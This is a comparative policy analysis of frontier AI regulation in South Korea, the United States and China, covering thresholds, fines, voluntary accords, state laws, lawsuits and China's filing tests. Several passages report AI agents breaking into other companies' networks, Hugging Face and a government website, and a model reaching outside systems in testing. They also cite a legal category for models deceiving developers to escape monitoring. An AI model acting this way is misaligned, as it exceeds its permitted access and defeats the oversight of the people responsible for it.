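South Korea was the first country to combine a national AI strategy, an industrial policy and regulation in a single law, according to *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies. Under the Act, the Ministry of Science and ICT draws up a master plan every three years, and a committee under the president approves it. The committee can recommend changes to the law, and the ministry concerned must plan how to make them. Other articles provide support for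 research, training data, data centres and small companies. Lee (2026) reports in *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* that lawmakers say 80 to 90 per cent of the Act is about promotion.

The regulatory part covers three categories of AI, which can overlap. High-impact AI is the category that affects most Korean companies. It covers systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights in fields the law lists, including energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, police use of biometric data, hiring, lending, transport and the grading of schoolchildren.

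Companies must decide for themselves, before launch, whether their product belongs in this category. 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, a column by a practising lawyer, explains that for a product in a listed field, the company must also weigh how serious and frequent the harm could be and how far a person really controls the outcome. Software that ranks job applicants would probably fall into the category even if a manager signs off on the ranking, while software that corrects spelling in their applications probably would not. A company that cannot decide may ask the ministry for a ruling.

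According to the law firm Cooley, a company with a high-impact system must be able to explain the system's results and the main criteria behind them, protect users, ensure that a person can intervene, and document all this. It also has a weaker duty to make an effort to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights.

A bank that builds its own software to screen loan applications could avoid these rules by arguing that it provides loans, not AI, and so is not an AI business under the Act. ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026) reports this warning from the lawyer Kang Ji-won, who pointed out that applicants have little chance of challenging an assessment if they never learn that software made it.

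The main duty for generative AI is disclosure. Companies must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI and label its output, with a clearer notice on sound, images and video that people could mistake for real. The ministry's guidance is looser for content that stays inside a service, such as a chatbot's replies or a game character, than for files that users can download and share. Labels seem to take up much of the ministry's daily work. By September 2026 its help desk had received 461 online enquiries, 212 of them about transparency, according to the Electronic Times' *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026).

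### What Article 32 requires of the most powerful systems

Article 32 is the part of the Act aimed at frontier AI. The ministry calls the systems it covers "high-performance" AI. The Assembly left the details to the enforcement decree, under which a system must meet all three of these conditions:

1. Its training used at least 10^26 FLOP in total.
2. It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
3. It could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

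According to ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026), the operator of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks during development and operation, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the science minister.

A developer knows roughly how much compute it used, but the other two conditions depend on judgment. Since all three must hold, an operator can argue that the article does not apply by disputing any one of them. Systems may also stop meeting the state-of-the-art condition as they age, because a model that led the field in 2025 no longer does so at the end of 2026. In the EU, by contrast, training above 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that the developer has to rebut.

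The Korean conditions address a common objection to compute thresholds, that a large training run does not by itself make a model dangerous. However, a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP falls outside Article 32 no matter how dangerous it turns out to be, whereas the European Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk.

The ministry does not appear to have announced that any system meets the three conditions. Outside estimates put several American models above 10^26 FLOP as early as 2025, so the compute condition probably does not exclude all of them. A model that can break into a well-defended company network without help would also seem to meet the other two. Operators may have filed reports that the ministry has not disclosed, or may have concluded that they are exempt. The public cannot tell which, and this matters more than the exact threshold because the article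 relies on companies to report on themselves.

The law makes it easier to reach foreign companies. A company with no office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or a million daily users in the country. The US Commerce Department's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, lists these thresholds. The representative answers the ministry's questions and handles safety reports. Japan's Act does not require such a representative, and Japanese officials found in 2026 that some companies had not cooperated with their inquiries.

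South Korea also has a body that could check what operators claim. The government opened the AI Safety Institute in November 2024, a month before the Act passed, inside a state-funded electronics research institute. Article 12 tasks it with analysing risks, developing standards and methods for safety evaluation, and working with institutes abroad. The institute took part in the multilingual testing exercise that Singapore led in 2025, which included prompts in Korean.

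The institute was still building a national evaluation system in October 2026, when a reporter visited it for 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*. The article discussed it alongside Selectstar, a private company that attacks clients' AI services to find their weaknesses, and described trustworthiness as a new field in which countries and companies compete. Few British officials would describe their own institute that way, but the description fits the prediction well because it treats safety as another area in which Korean industry can excel.

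### A year or more without fines

The ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year, lasting until 22 January 2027 or later. During it, the ministry will generally not carry out fact-finding investigations or impose fines. The duties are already in force, so a company that ignores them is breaking the law even if nobody penalises it.

The ministry kept an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations, and may investigate and fine in those cases. It can still order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. But that power would be hard to use well without an investigation, and a company that defied the order would risk only a small fine.

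Even after the grace period, the maximum fine will be 30 million won. According to Cooley, companies can be fined for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative, refusing an inspection or disobeying an order. The operator of a frontier system would therefore be fined for poor safety work only after disobeying an order to improve. Japan's planned law would work similarly, but with a maximum fine about thirty times larger. Korean law also punishes other AI offences more heavily than the Act does. In 2021 the privacy regulator fined the start-up behind the chatbot Iluda 103 million won for misusing personal data.

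South Korea's limits on nuclear liability suggest that this is an old pattern, in which the state supervises a favoured industry but caps what a failure can cost it. The comparison is imperfect, because liability payments compensate victims and fines punish breaches. Someone harmed by an AI system can still sue under ordinary Korean law.

### Criticism from companies and from campaigners

ITIF published its analysis in late September 2025, three weeks after the first draft of the decree. It praised the Act's strategy and support for industry but criticized its regulatory provisions. It wanted the Assembly to remove compute from Article 32, arguing that compute does not reliably predict risk. It also wanted to drop compulsory labels, arguing that they are easy to strip out and do little against disinformation or fraud. It proposed that the AI Safety Institute test systems already in use and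 publish its findings, and it asked for a grace period before any fines.

ITIF is right that compute predicts danger poorly, and testing finished systems would produce better evidence than a company's report on itself. But testing only after release would come too late to prevent irreversible harm. ITIF's complaint about process would be fairer if the duties carried real penalties.

Korean companies worried more about not knowing how to comply. In December 2025, 98 per cent of 101 local AI start-ups told the Startup Alliance, an industry support group, that they were not ready to comply. One lawmaker proposed postponing the Act until 2029. On 24 December, after inviting comments on the decree, the ministry said it would keep the text largely as drafted, including the compute threshold and the labels. It would not suspend the duties, but it would enforce them flexibly and withhold fines for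 a time (Yoo 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*).

Campaigners thought the Act protected people too little. South Korea's human rights commission warned that the decree was so unclear it would leave loopholes. Lee gives the example of Grok, the xAI model that in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. The Act would require a label on such an image, with a possible fine for leaving it off. The victim would have to rely on a separate law against sexual deepfakes, which allows up to five years in prison.

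### Nine bills in six weeks

Members of the Assembly began trying to amend the Act almost at once. The first set of changes, which took effect on 21 July 2026, mostly added measures to promote AI. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) reports that public bodies must now consider AI products first when buying, and that the government must support people who struggle to use AI.

*고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) surveys nine further bills that members introduced between 22 June and 3 August. Two of them would tighten control over advanced AI. One, from Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party and his co-sponsors, would let the state designate and manage models that pose a grave risk to national security or public safety. The sponsors argued that the Act has only general rules on high-impact AI and no adequate system for managing high-risk models or the cyberattacks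 they make possible, which suggests that they find its Article 32 inadequate. The other, from Kim Hyun of the governing Democratic Party, would have companies set an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risk of connecting it to outside systems.

Other bills would lighten the rules. One would exempt minor edits, such as colour correction, from labelling, and another would clarify that developers may train on non-personal data. A member of the small Progressive Party wanted to extend the high-impact category to software that assigns work and manages staff. Both large parties sponsored some bills that add duties and some that adjust the labelling rules to suit companies. In early August all the bills were at an early stage, and most such bills never become law.

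The government preferred guidance. On 21 August it adopted national AI ethics principles under Article 27 of the Act. They have no legal force, but officials are supposed to base the guidelines for each sector on them. A footnote cites a developer's disclosure that one of its models had reached outside systems during testing, according to a summary on the developers' forum PyTorchKR. In September the ministry began revising its guideline on high-impact AI to clarify the criteria. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, argued for responsible development over slowing down, which the Seoul Shinmun reported under a headline that South Korea had no room to slow down. 정 (2026), in *[이슈플러스] AGI 향해 질주하는 AI…속도조절론 속 한국 해법은 '안전한 가속'* summed up the country's answer to calls for a slowdown as "safe acceleration".

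On 6 November the president's committee, now called the National AI Strategy Committee, adopted a framework for future AI legislation. It had counted 477 bills mentioning AI that members of the current Assembly introduced in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's full four-year term. The count includes bills that promote AI or mention it in passing, so it measures legislative activity on AI rather than support for strict regulation.

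*AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) describes the principles. Ministries should amend the Basic Act or another existing law before proposing a new one. Defence is an exception because the Basic Act does not cover it, and there may be others where speed would help industry, such as data centres. Ministries should also clarify companies' existing duties before adding more. If misuse of AI creates an actual danger to life, safety or fundamental rights that existing laws cannot deal with, the government will legislate quickly.

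The committee also created seven task forces. One must find ten ways to prepare the national AI plan for superintelligence by June 2027, and another must produce a system for diagnosing AI security weaknesses by March. A third must test at least ten combinations of Korean AI models and Korean chips.

### Developmental record or foreign model

Much of the Act's regulatory vocabulary resembles the EU's. The EU's law also applies stricter rules to AI used in hiring, lending, education and police biometrics, requires labels on synthetic content, and makes foreign developers appoint a representative. The EU finished its law about six months before the Assembly voted, so Korean drafters had time to learn from it.

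The compute threshold more likely came from the United States, though not from California's current law. The ministry's draft decree contained the figure of 10^26 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before California's governor signed the state's frontier AI act. President Biden's 2023 executive order had already used it.

Copying foreign laws cannot explain South Korea's penalties. The EU's maximum fine for large developers rises with worldwide turnover. South Korea adopted similar categories but capped the fine at an amount a medium-sized company would hardly notice. It also set a compute threshold ten times higher and added two more conditions, so a Korean developer would face European duties long before Korean ones. When the drafters departed from foreign models, they nearly always moved in the direction one would expect from the nuclear research.

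The government's description of the stakes fits too. The committee wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers and an "irreplaceable" part of the AI supply chain, as 박 (2026) reports in *국가AI전략위 2기, 기술·의제 등 글로벌 AI 핵심 공급망 박차*. The people in charge also fit the proposal's picture of bureaucrats and business making policy together. Bae used to run LG's AI research, and Ha Jung-woo, who chairs the committee's meetings as vice-chair, led AI research at Naver, the country's largest internet company.

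Economic interest could also explain all this, since South Korea has several AI developers of its own and makes many of the world's memory chips. The change of government in 2025 does not help decide between the two explanations, because the conservatives and progressives who carried through the same law both wanted the industry to grow. Simple protectionism fits less well. A rule that applies only above 10^26 FLOP would affect American companies first, so a protectionist government would have been eager to enforce it. American trade pressure on Korean digital rules gives South Korea another reason for restraint.

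A second prediction, based on the 2008 protests against American beef rather than on the nuclear research, was that South Korea would tighten its rules when the public forced it to. That has happened with sexual deepfakes. In 2024, after Korean Telegram users had circulated fake sexual images, mostly of underage girls, the Assembly made it a crime even to view such material. The November framework nearly makes this sequence official policy, since it promises fast legislation once a danger has become real. For frontier AI, this approach has the same weakness as Japan's agile governance, because officials would act only after an accident.

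However, lawmakers do not seem to have needed a public revolt to adopt the Act's safety duties. They wrote them in advance into a law promoting AI, whose full title mentions both the development of AI and a foundation of trust. They may have thought that people would not use AI that nobody supervised, and that foreigners would not buy it. Kim Hyun also introduced her bill on agents early, in June, before OpenAI told Australia in September that its agents had broken into a government website.

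The nuclear record is least useful for understanding the National Assembly. Park's officials could build reactors without worrying much about parliament, and according to the researchers' proposal, Korean civil society grew only after the transition to democracy in the late 1980s. The 477 bills come from a legislature in which members of every party compete to propose AI rules. The committee's framework is partly an attempt by the executive to regain control of that process. Ministries will have to follow it when they draft laws, but members of the Assembly can still introduce any bill they like.

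## The United States: voluntary federal commitments, state laws and lawsuits

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI, whereas South Korea put promotion, safety duties and penalties into one statute under one ministry. President Trump has a written agreement with six companies, three states have passed laws that bind the largest developers, and state attorneys general, a federal commission and private lawyers are pursuing some of the same companies. The older research on American regulation would have predicted the state laws and the legal action, but not the agreement.

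### The same company under two legal systems

Kagan calls the American pattern adversarial legalism. Americans readily use rules and courts, and the parties' lawyers gather the evidence and drive the case, work that a judge or official would do in Europe. Kagan traces the pattern to distrust. From the 1960s Americans wanted government to protect them more but trusted neither officials nor business, so Congress divided power among many agencies and constrained each with detailed statutes.

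Kagan and Axelrad, in *Regulatory Encounters*, a collection from 2000, tried to find out what this costs and whether it protects people any better. Their contributors looked for multinational companies that did the same work in the United States and in at least one other rich democracy. After more than a hundred exploratory interviews they completed ten case studies, usually in return for hiding the company's name, and in many of them they read the company's own files. Since the company and the activity stayed the same, differences in its experience should come mostly from the legal system. Six of the cases show the pattern:

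| Activity | Abroad | United States | Protection of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposing of waste from a metals factory | Japan: no fine, ever | Heavy fines | Same practices, according to managers, and more careful in Japan |
| Controlling waste water from an electronics factory | Japan: no costly penalties | Costly penalties | More consistent in Japan, despite stricter American standards |
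| Approval of plans to clean up contaminated sites | Britain: about 1 year; Netherlands: just over 5 | 11 and 15 years | No better, and the clean-up started later |
| Air permits for car paint shops | Germany: 5 and 17 months | Over 4 years at both plants | Similar equipment, slightly tighter American limits |
| Permits for rubbish dumps | Britain: 8 years; Netherlands: about 5 | Pennsylvania: about 5 years; California: 11 | Thicker liners in the United States |
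| Dismissing staff | Canada: 7 per cent sued | 23 per cent sued | The American branch gave fewer staff a probation period first |

In the United States the companies spent more on lawyers, consultants and records kept only to prove compliance. They minded these costs more than any difference in the standards. Conflict also changed how people behaved. Managers at the American metals plant dreaded inspectors' visits, while workers at its Japanese counterpart thought of the waste rules as company policy.

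Five of the ten cases showed no extra protection in the United States, and in three more the researchers could not say whether the extra protection was worth its cost. The thicker liners, for instance, came from a detailed federal rule. Opponents of the California dump won mostly parkland, tree planting and road fees through their lawsuits, worth about $10 million, and some of this was miles from the site.

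Kagan admits that his sample was "opportunistic". Some companies suggested the topic themselves and may have chosen the area where American officials annoyed them most. The researchers often could not ask those officials for their side. All the companies were large, and Kagan cites a study which found that Japanese carmakers' big plants in Japan were safer than their American ones, while small Japanese parts suppliers had a worse safety record than small American ones. The lack of small companies in the sample matters less for AI, because frontier developers are also large, with legal departments and many people watching them.

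In two of the book's cases, however, a company that wanted to license a genetically engineered medicine or launch a new chemical dealt with a single expert agency in Washington, met little legal conflict and found the American process at least as efficient as the European one. For a new chemical, the Environmental Protection Agency had 90 days to ask for a deeper analysis. Of the programmes in the book, these two are the most similar to what a federal licence for frontier models would be. They suggest that adversarial legalism owes more to divided authority than to an American love of litigation, and authority over frontier AI is highly divided.

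### Washington's agreements with the developers

Presidents of both parties have asked frontier developers for voluntary commitments. In July 2023, seven companies promised the Biden White House that they would let outsiders test their models before release. That October, Biden ordered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to report their safety tests, using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In June 2025, his administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which continued to test models by agreement with their developers.

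President Trump signed an order on the security of frontier models on 2 June 2026. Haggard and McKinney note that it works through voluntary engagement with developers. A separate framework was to supply the detail, but three months later the government had not published it. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, campaign groups asked Trump to release the text and described a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access to frontier AI.

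Such secrecy would be hard to maintain with a binding rule, which an American agency must normally publish in draft and be ready to defend in court. A voluntary framework requires neither and leaves opponents very little to sue over. Kagan similarly observed that legal conflict in the United States is so slow and expensive that most people settle informally to avoid it. Adversarial legalism may therefore have produced the June order by leading officials to find a way around it.

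The agreement of 29 September was at least public. AI agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer, and some developers' own chiefs had suggested slowing down. Trump then signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", usually called the Accord, with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

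1. It monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. The areas include cybersecurity, biology and chemical threats, and the controls should stop a model from getting into systems it has no business in.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes what they find.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside makes the same check.
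4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Vice President JD Vance spoke in favour of working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, was more favourable. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomed the Accord as a path to a self-regulatory standard, though one that leaves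 several questions open.

Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On the day of the signing, he ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), so the task force that looks after the Accord is called the Super Intelligence Force. The task force adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and one of his deputies is Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025.

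On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. By 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold the board committee's first meeting, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. SpaceX now appears on the list of companies in place of xAI, which it owns.

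Oddly, the companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will presumably check. Each company writes its own standards. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Under the Accord, their reports go to the company's board, and it does not provide for publishing them.

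Another gap is that no oversight board inspects the auditors whom the six companies must find by December 31. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warns that careful auditors will lose business to careless ones unless there are rules for both. Both pieces come from firms that sell such audits and would probably benefit from accreditation. But their case has a precedent in the board that Congress created in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies, after a leading accounting firm had approved Enron's misleading accounts.

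### Three state laws

California passed the first American statute aimed at frontier developers, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law relies mainly on disclosure and took effect in January 2026. In 2024 Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to undergo yearly outside audits.

SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and puts its heaviest duties on those whose annual revenue, with their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say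 how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months. Britain's parliamentary committee had complained that British law contained no such requirement.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's network without injuring anyone might therefore not count.

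The law protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and large developers must give them an anonymous channel inside the company. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. Only the state attorney general can enforce the rest of the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is well above South Korea's maximum but very small for a company with revenue of $17 billion a quarter.

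New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They have already begun to register with the state. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The legislature's original bill would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the Act close to California's law.

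Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. It takes effect on the same day as New York's. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The companies that signed the Accord will have auditors a year earlier, but after that a large developer without one will be breaking Illinois law.

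The three states' laws are more compatible than American federalism might suggest. They cover much the same handful of companies and require much the same document, so a developer can write one framework for all three states. The deadlines differ, and the simplest way to comply is to meet the shortest. State legislatures seem to have copied one another, which Kagan's account of fragmented authority doesn't predict.

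In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so overriding one takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. Congress has so far refused to override them, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarises a later White House proposal that would override state laws without creating a new regulator. The proposal has not become law. The administration prefers to cooperate with companies, but it has prepared to sue the states, using adversarial legalism to reduce regulation.

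### What lawsuits and subpoenas can find out

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". Tech Policy Press, which reported the suits, counts more than a dozen private cases over similar harms.

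In the same week, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas, which a court can enforce. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. No AI statute gave it this power, so it is using its general authority over unfair or deceptive business practices, which is much older than the AI industry. Duball noted that Trump had left the commission off his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

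A law against deception gives the voluntary documents more force than they seem to have. If a company publishes a safety framework and ignores it, a regulator may be able to argue that it misled its customers. The Federal Trade Commission built much of American privacy enforcement by holding companies to privacy policies that no federal law had required them to write. The Accord has no penalties of its own, but an attorney general could similarly cite a company's signature on it in a complaint.

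Unfortunately, the threat of lawsuits encourages companies to write vaguely. Once a promise can be used in court, lawyers edit it, and a vague framework is legally safer than an exact one. Kagan found that regulators and companies share less information when each expects the other to use it in a legal case. The British institute largely avoids this problem because it cannot punish anyone.

Each American route relies on a different kind of evidence. The Accord relies on the company's own monitoring, once an auditor hired by the company agrees with it. California requires the company to publish its own account and protects employees who contradict it. Illinois will add a mandatory audit. Plaintiffs and investigators who issue subpoenas suspect that the public account is wrong and that the company's emails are a more accurate record.

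That suspicion has some support. Duball describes a New York Times report, based on OpenAI emails, that the company's staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Executives had asked for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. No safety framework would have revealed this, and it came out because someone showed the emails to a reporter.

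The break-in also led Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, and the law firm Gerstein Harrow to file a class action against OpenAI in a San Francisco court under California's computer fraud law. According to Duball, they also rely on SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the agents acted on their own. If a court accepts this argument, a law the legislature wrote to require disclosure will also help determine who pays for damage.

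US securities law also requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose the risks they know of, and shareholders can sue over what they leave out. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and conceded that errors, misalignment or security failures in autonomous systems could do real harm. The company has other reasons to give such warnings, since its chief executive often gives them, but a false reassurance in the prospectus would have been a legal risk.

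All of this evidence arrives late because discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, begins only after someone has sued, and most people sue after they have been harmed. Like Japan's agile governance, litigation can therefore provide lessons from small, frequent harms, but not in time to prevent a single enormous one.

### Divided power and American companies

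The older research predicted that several centres of power would make rules at once, that the science would be openly disputed, and that courts would settle the disputes. The first prediction was right. The White House, the Federal Trade Commission, three legislatures, nine attorneys general and some private lawyers are all making or enforcing frontier AI policy in some form, and none can overrule all the others.

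Disputes over the science of AI risk have hardly begun. Federal agencies had to publish risk assessments for chemicals, but none has to publish one for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the government's access to models is confidential, so outsiders have little to challenge. The lawsuits are instead about what the company knew and when. The states' suits are only months old, and no one can yet say how judges will treat them.

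The Accord is hard to classify. It is an agreement between officials and a few companies, with no penalty and much mutual praise, and so resembles Japanese guidance. The government has some leverage, as the Japanese ministry did when it made requests. In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to another White House *Fact Sheet* (2026), and a company with such a contract has a reason to stay on good terms with the president. But American companies lack the long relationships with officials that supported Japanese guidance, because they know that the next administration may cancel the arrangement, as this one cancelled Biden's order.

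Economic interest is a simpler explanation for federal leniency. Most frontier developers are American, and the government wants them to stay ahead of China. Even Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the most vocal advocate of a slower pace, talked about winning after the September meeting. However, the same interest should be strongest in California, where most of these developers have their headquarters, and California was the first state to impose binding rules on them. Party explains part of this, since Democrats govern all three states with frontier laws. Economic interest still seems to have affected how strict California's law was, because Newsom signed the disclosure bill after vetoing a tougher one. The law relies on published documents, whistleblowers and a right to sue, as American environmental statutes have for fifty years.

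American methods are also more effective than they would be elsewhere because the companies are based in the United States. A court in San Francisco can order OpenAI to hand over emails and have its engineers testify, whereas Britain's institute can only ask for cooperation. Officials in London or Tokyo can read the frameworks that California requires developers to publish, so they get some of the benefit of its law.

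Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas, neither of which requires the president's agreement. Passing a statute is harder because Trump opposes federal AI legislation and Democrats lack the two-thirds of each house needed to override a veto.

If the new majority does enact a bill, Kagan's theory implies that the statute will set thresholds and deadlines and let outsiders sue when officials fail to act, because a Congress that distrusts the president tries to leave his agencies little discretion. A Democratic Congress did this in 1972 with the Clean Water Act, which it passed over Richard Nixon's veto. Developers might support such a bill, since many of them want a single federal law to replace the state ones, and the new majority could ask for binding duties in exchange.

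## China: state filing and security assessment

In China, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before opening a chatbot to the public. No American state yet requires officials to examine AI services before release. The Chinese regulator built its system to control what chatbots tell people. The risks the British institute focuses on, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, entered Chinese policy later and mostly through non-binding documents.

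### Whether the theory applies

Vogel and Jasanoff studied countries where companies can sue their regulators and newspapers can embarrass ministers. In China, the Communist Party controls the courts and supervises the press, and officials choose whom to consult. The public may still have firm expectations about how the state should use knowledge, but it has few ways to enforce them.

In *The 'credibility paradox' in China's science communication* (2015), the sociologist Joy Zhang applied Jasanoff's concept to China by interviewing 21 environmental and biomedical scientists in Beijing, Wuhan and Hangzhou. The scientists thought that the more official backing a scientist had, the less people believed them. The state preferred to put forward "Big Experts", senior figures with high administrative posts who were good at adapting to political rhetoric, and listeners suspected a cover-up. Working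 scientists did better informally. One specialist in modified crops thought official outreach was a waste of time but described winning over fellow passengers on trains.

Officials also kept these scientists out of decisions. A professor complained that the city government asked her to comment on new industrial standards only after it had set them, and she did not know what data the figures were based on.

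The concept therefore applies, but it explains less than it does in a democracy. A British government that offends the public's sense of who is a proper expert may lose a minister or a policy, whereas a Chinese government loses credibility but usually goes ahead with the policy. The kind of knowledge the Party and the ministries want is a better predictor of Chinese rules. Zhang's evidence is also thin, because she interviewed scientists about the public but not the public itself, and none of the scientists worked on computing. The other half of the older research, on how officials deal with companies, applies more easily to China because it doesn't depend on a free press.

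### From chatbot to filing number

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures on generative AI. Article 17 requires a security assessment and filing for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". This phrase, which comes from a 2018 rule on online platforms, covers nearly any chatbot open to the public.

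The numbers that define a pass are in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since November 2025. A company that wants to launch a chatbot goes through these steps:

1. It cleans its training data. It rejects any source in which more than 5 per cent of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy". Staff then check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and 96 per cent must be clean. Software checks a tenth of the data, and there the figure is 98 per cent.
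2. It writes the tests: at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, 500 that the model must refuse to answer and 500 that it must not refuse. It also compiles a library of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering.
3. It runs the tests. People and software each mark the answers to at least 1,000 questions, and 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. In samples of 300, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the forbidden questions and at most 5 per cent of the permitted ones.
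4. It sends its self-assessment, test questions and keywords to the regulator's provincial office. The national office reviews the file after that. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor, puts the wait at three to six months.
5. After launch it updates the questions every month and the keywords every week, and takes measures such as suspending users who keep entering illegal content.

Since September 2025, a separate mandatory standard has also required the company to label the chatbot's output with a visible label and another in the file's metadata, as Tech Jacks Solutions explains. A company that builds an application on somebody else's filed model only has to register with the local office. The latest notice from 国家网信办, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), lists 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications by 31 October. It instructs companies to show users the model's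 name and its filing or registration number.

The Chinese word for filing, *bei'an*, suggests notification, but in practice a company waits for the regulator to accept the file before it launches. A developer in the EU sends its documents to the AI Office but can launch without waiting for acceptance. China's testing standard is formally a recommendation, but its drafters wrote it to support the filing reviews, so a company that departs from it has to persuade officials some other way. Harmonised standards in the EU work similarly.

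### What the regulator wanted to prevent

The standard's list of risks begins with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, followed by seven other political and public-order risks. It then covers discrimination, commercial violations such as stolen trade secrets, harm to individuals, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. Each political, public-order, or discrimination risk needs at least 50 test questions, while each of the others needs only 20.

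Many of these rules predate chatbots. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* finds that the prohibitions in a draft of the requirements generally matched China's 2019 rules for online content. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes between two kinds of risk listed in an earlier version: those that concern regulators everywhere, namely bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, and those involving China's political system and history, which reflect the country's tight internet censorship.

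A model cannot pass the assessment by refusing all sensitive questions. The test questions it must not refuse have to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The developer therefore has to train the model to give acceptable answers on topics where refusing would otherwise be safest.

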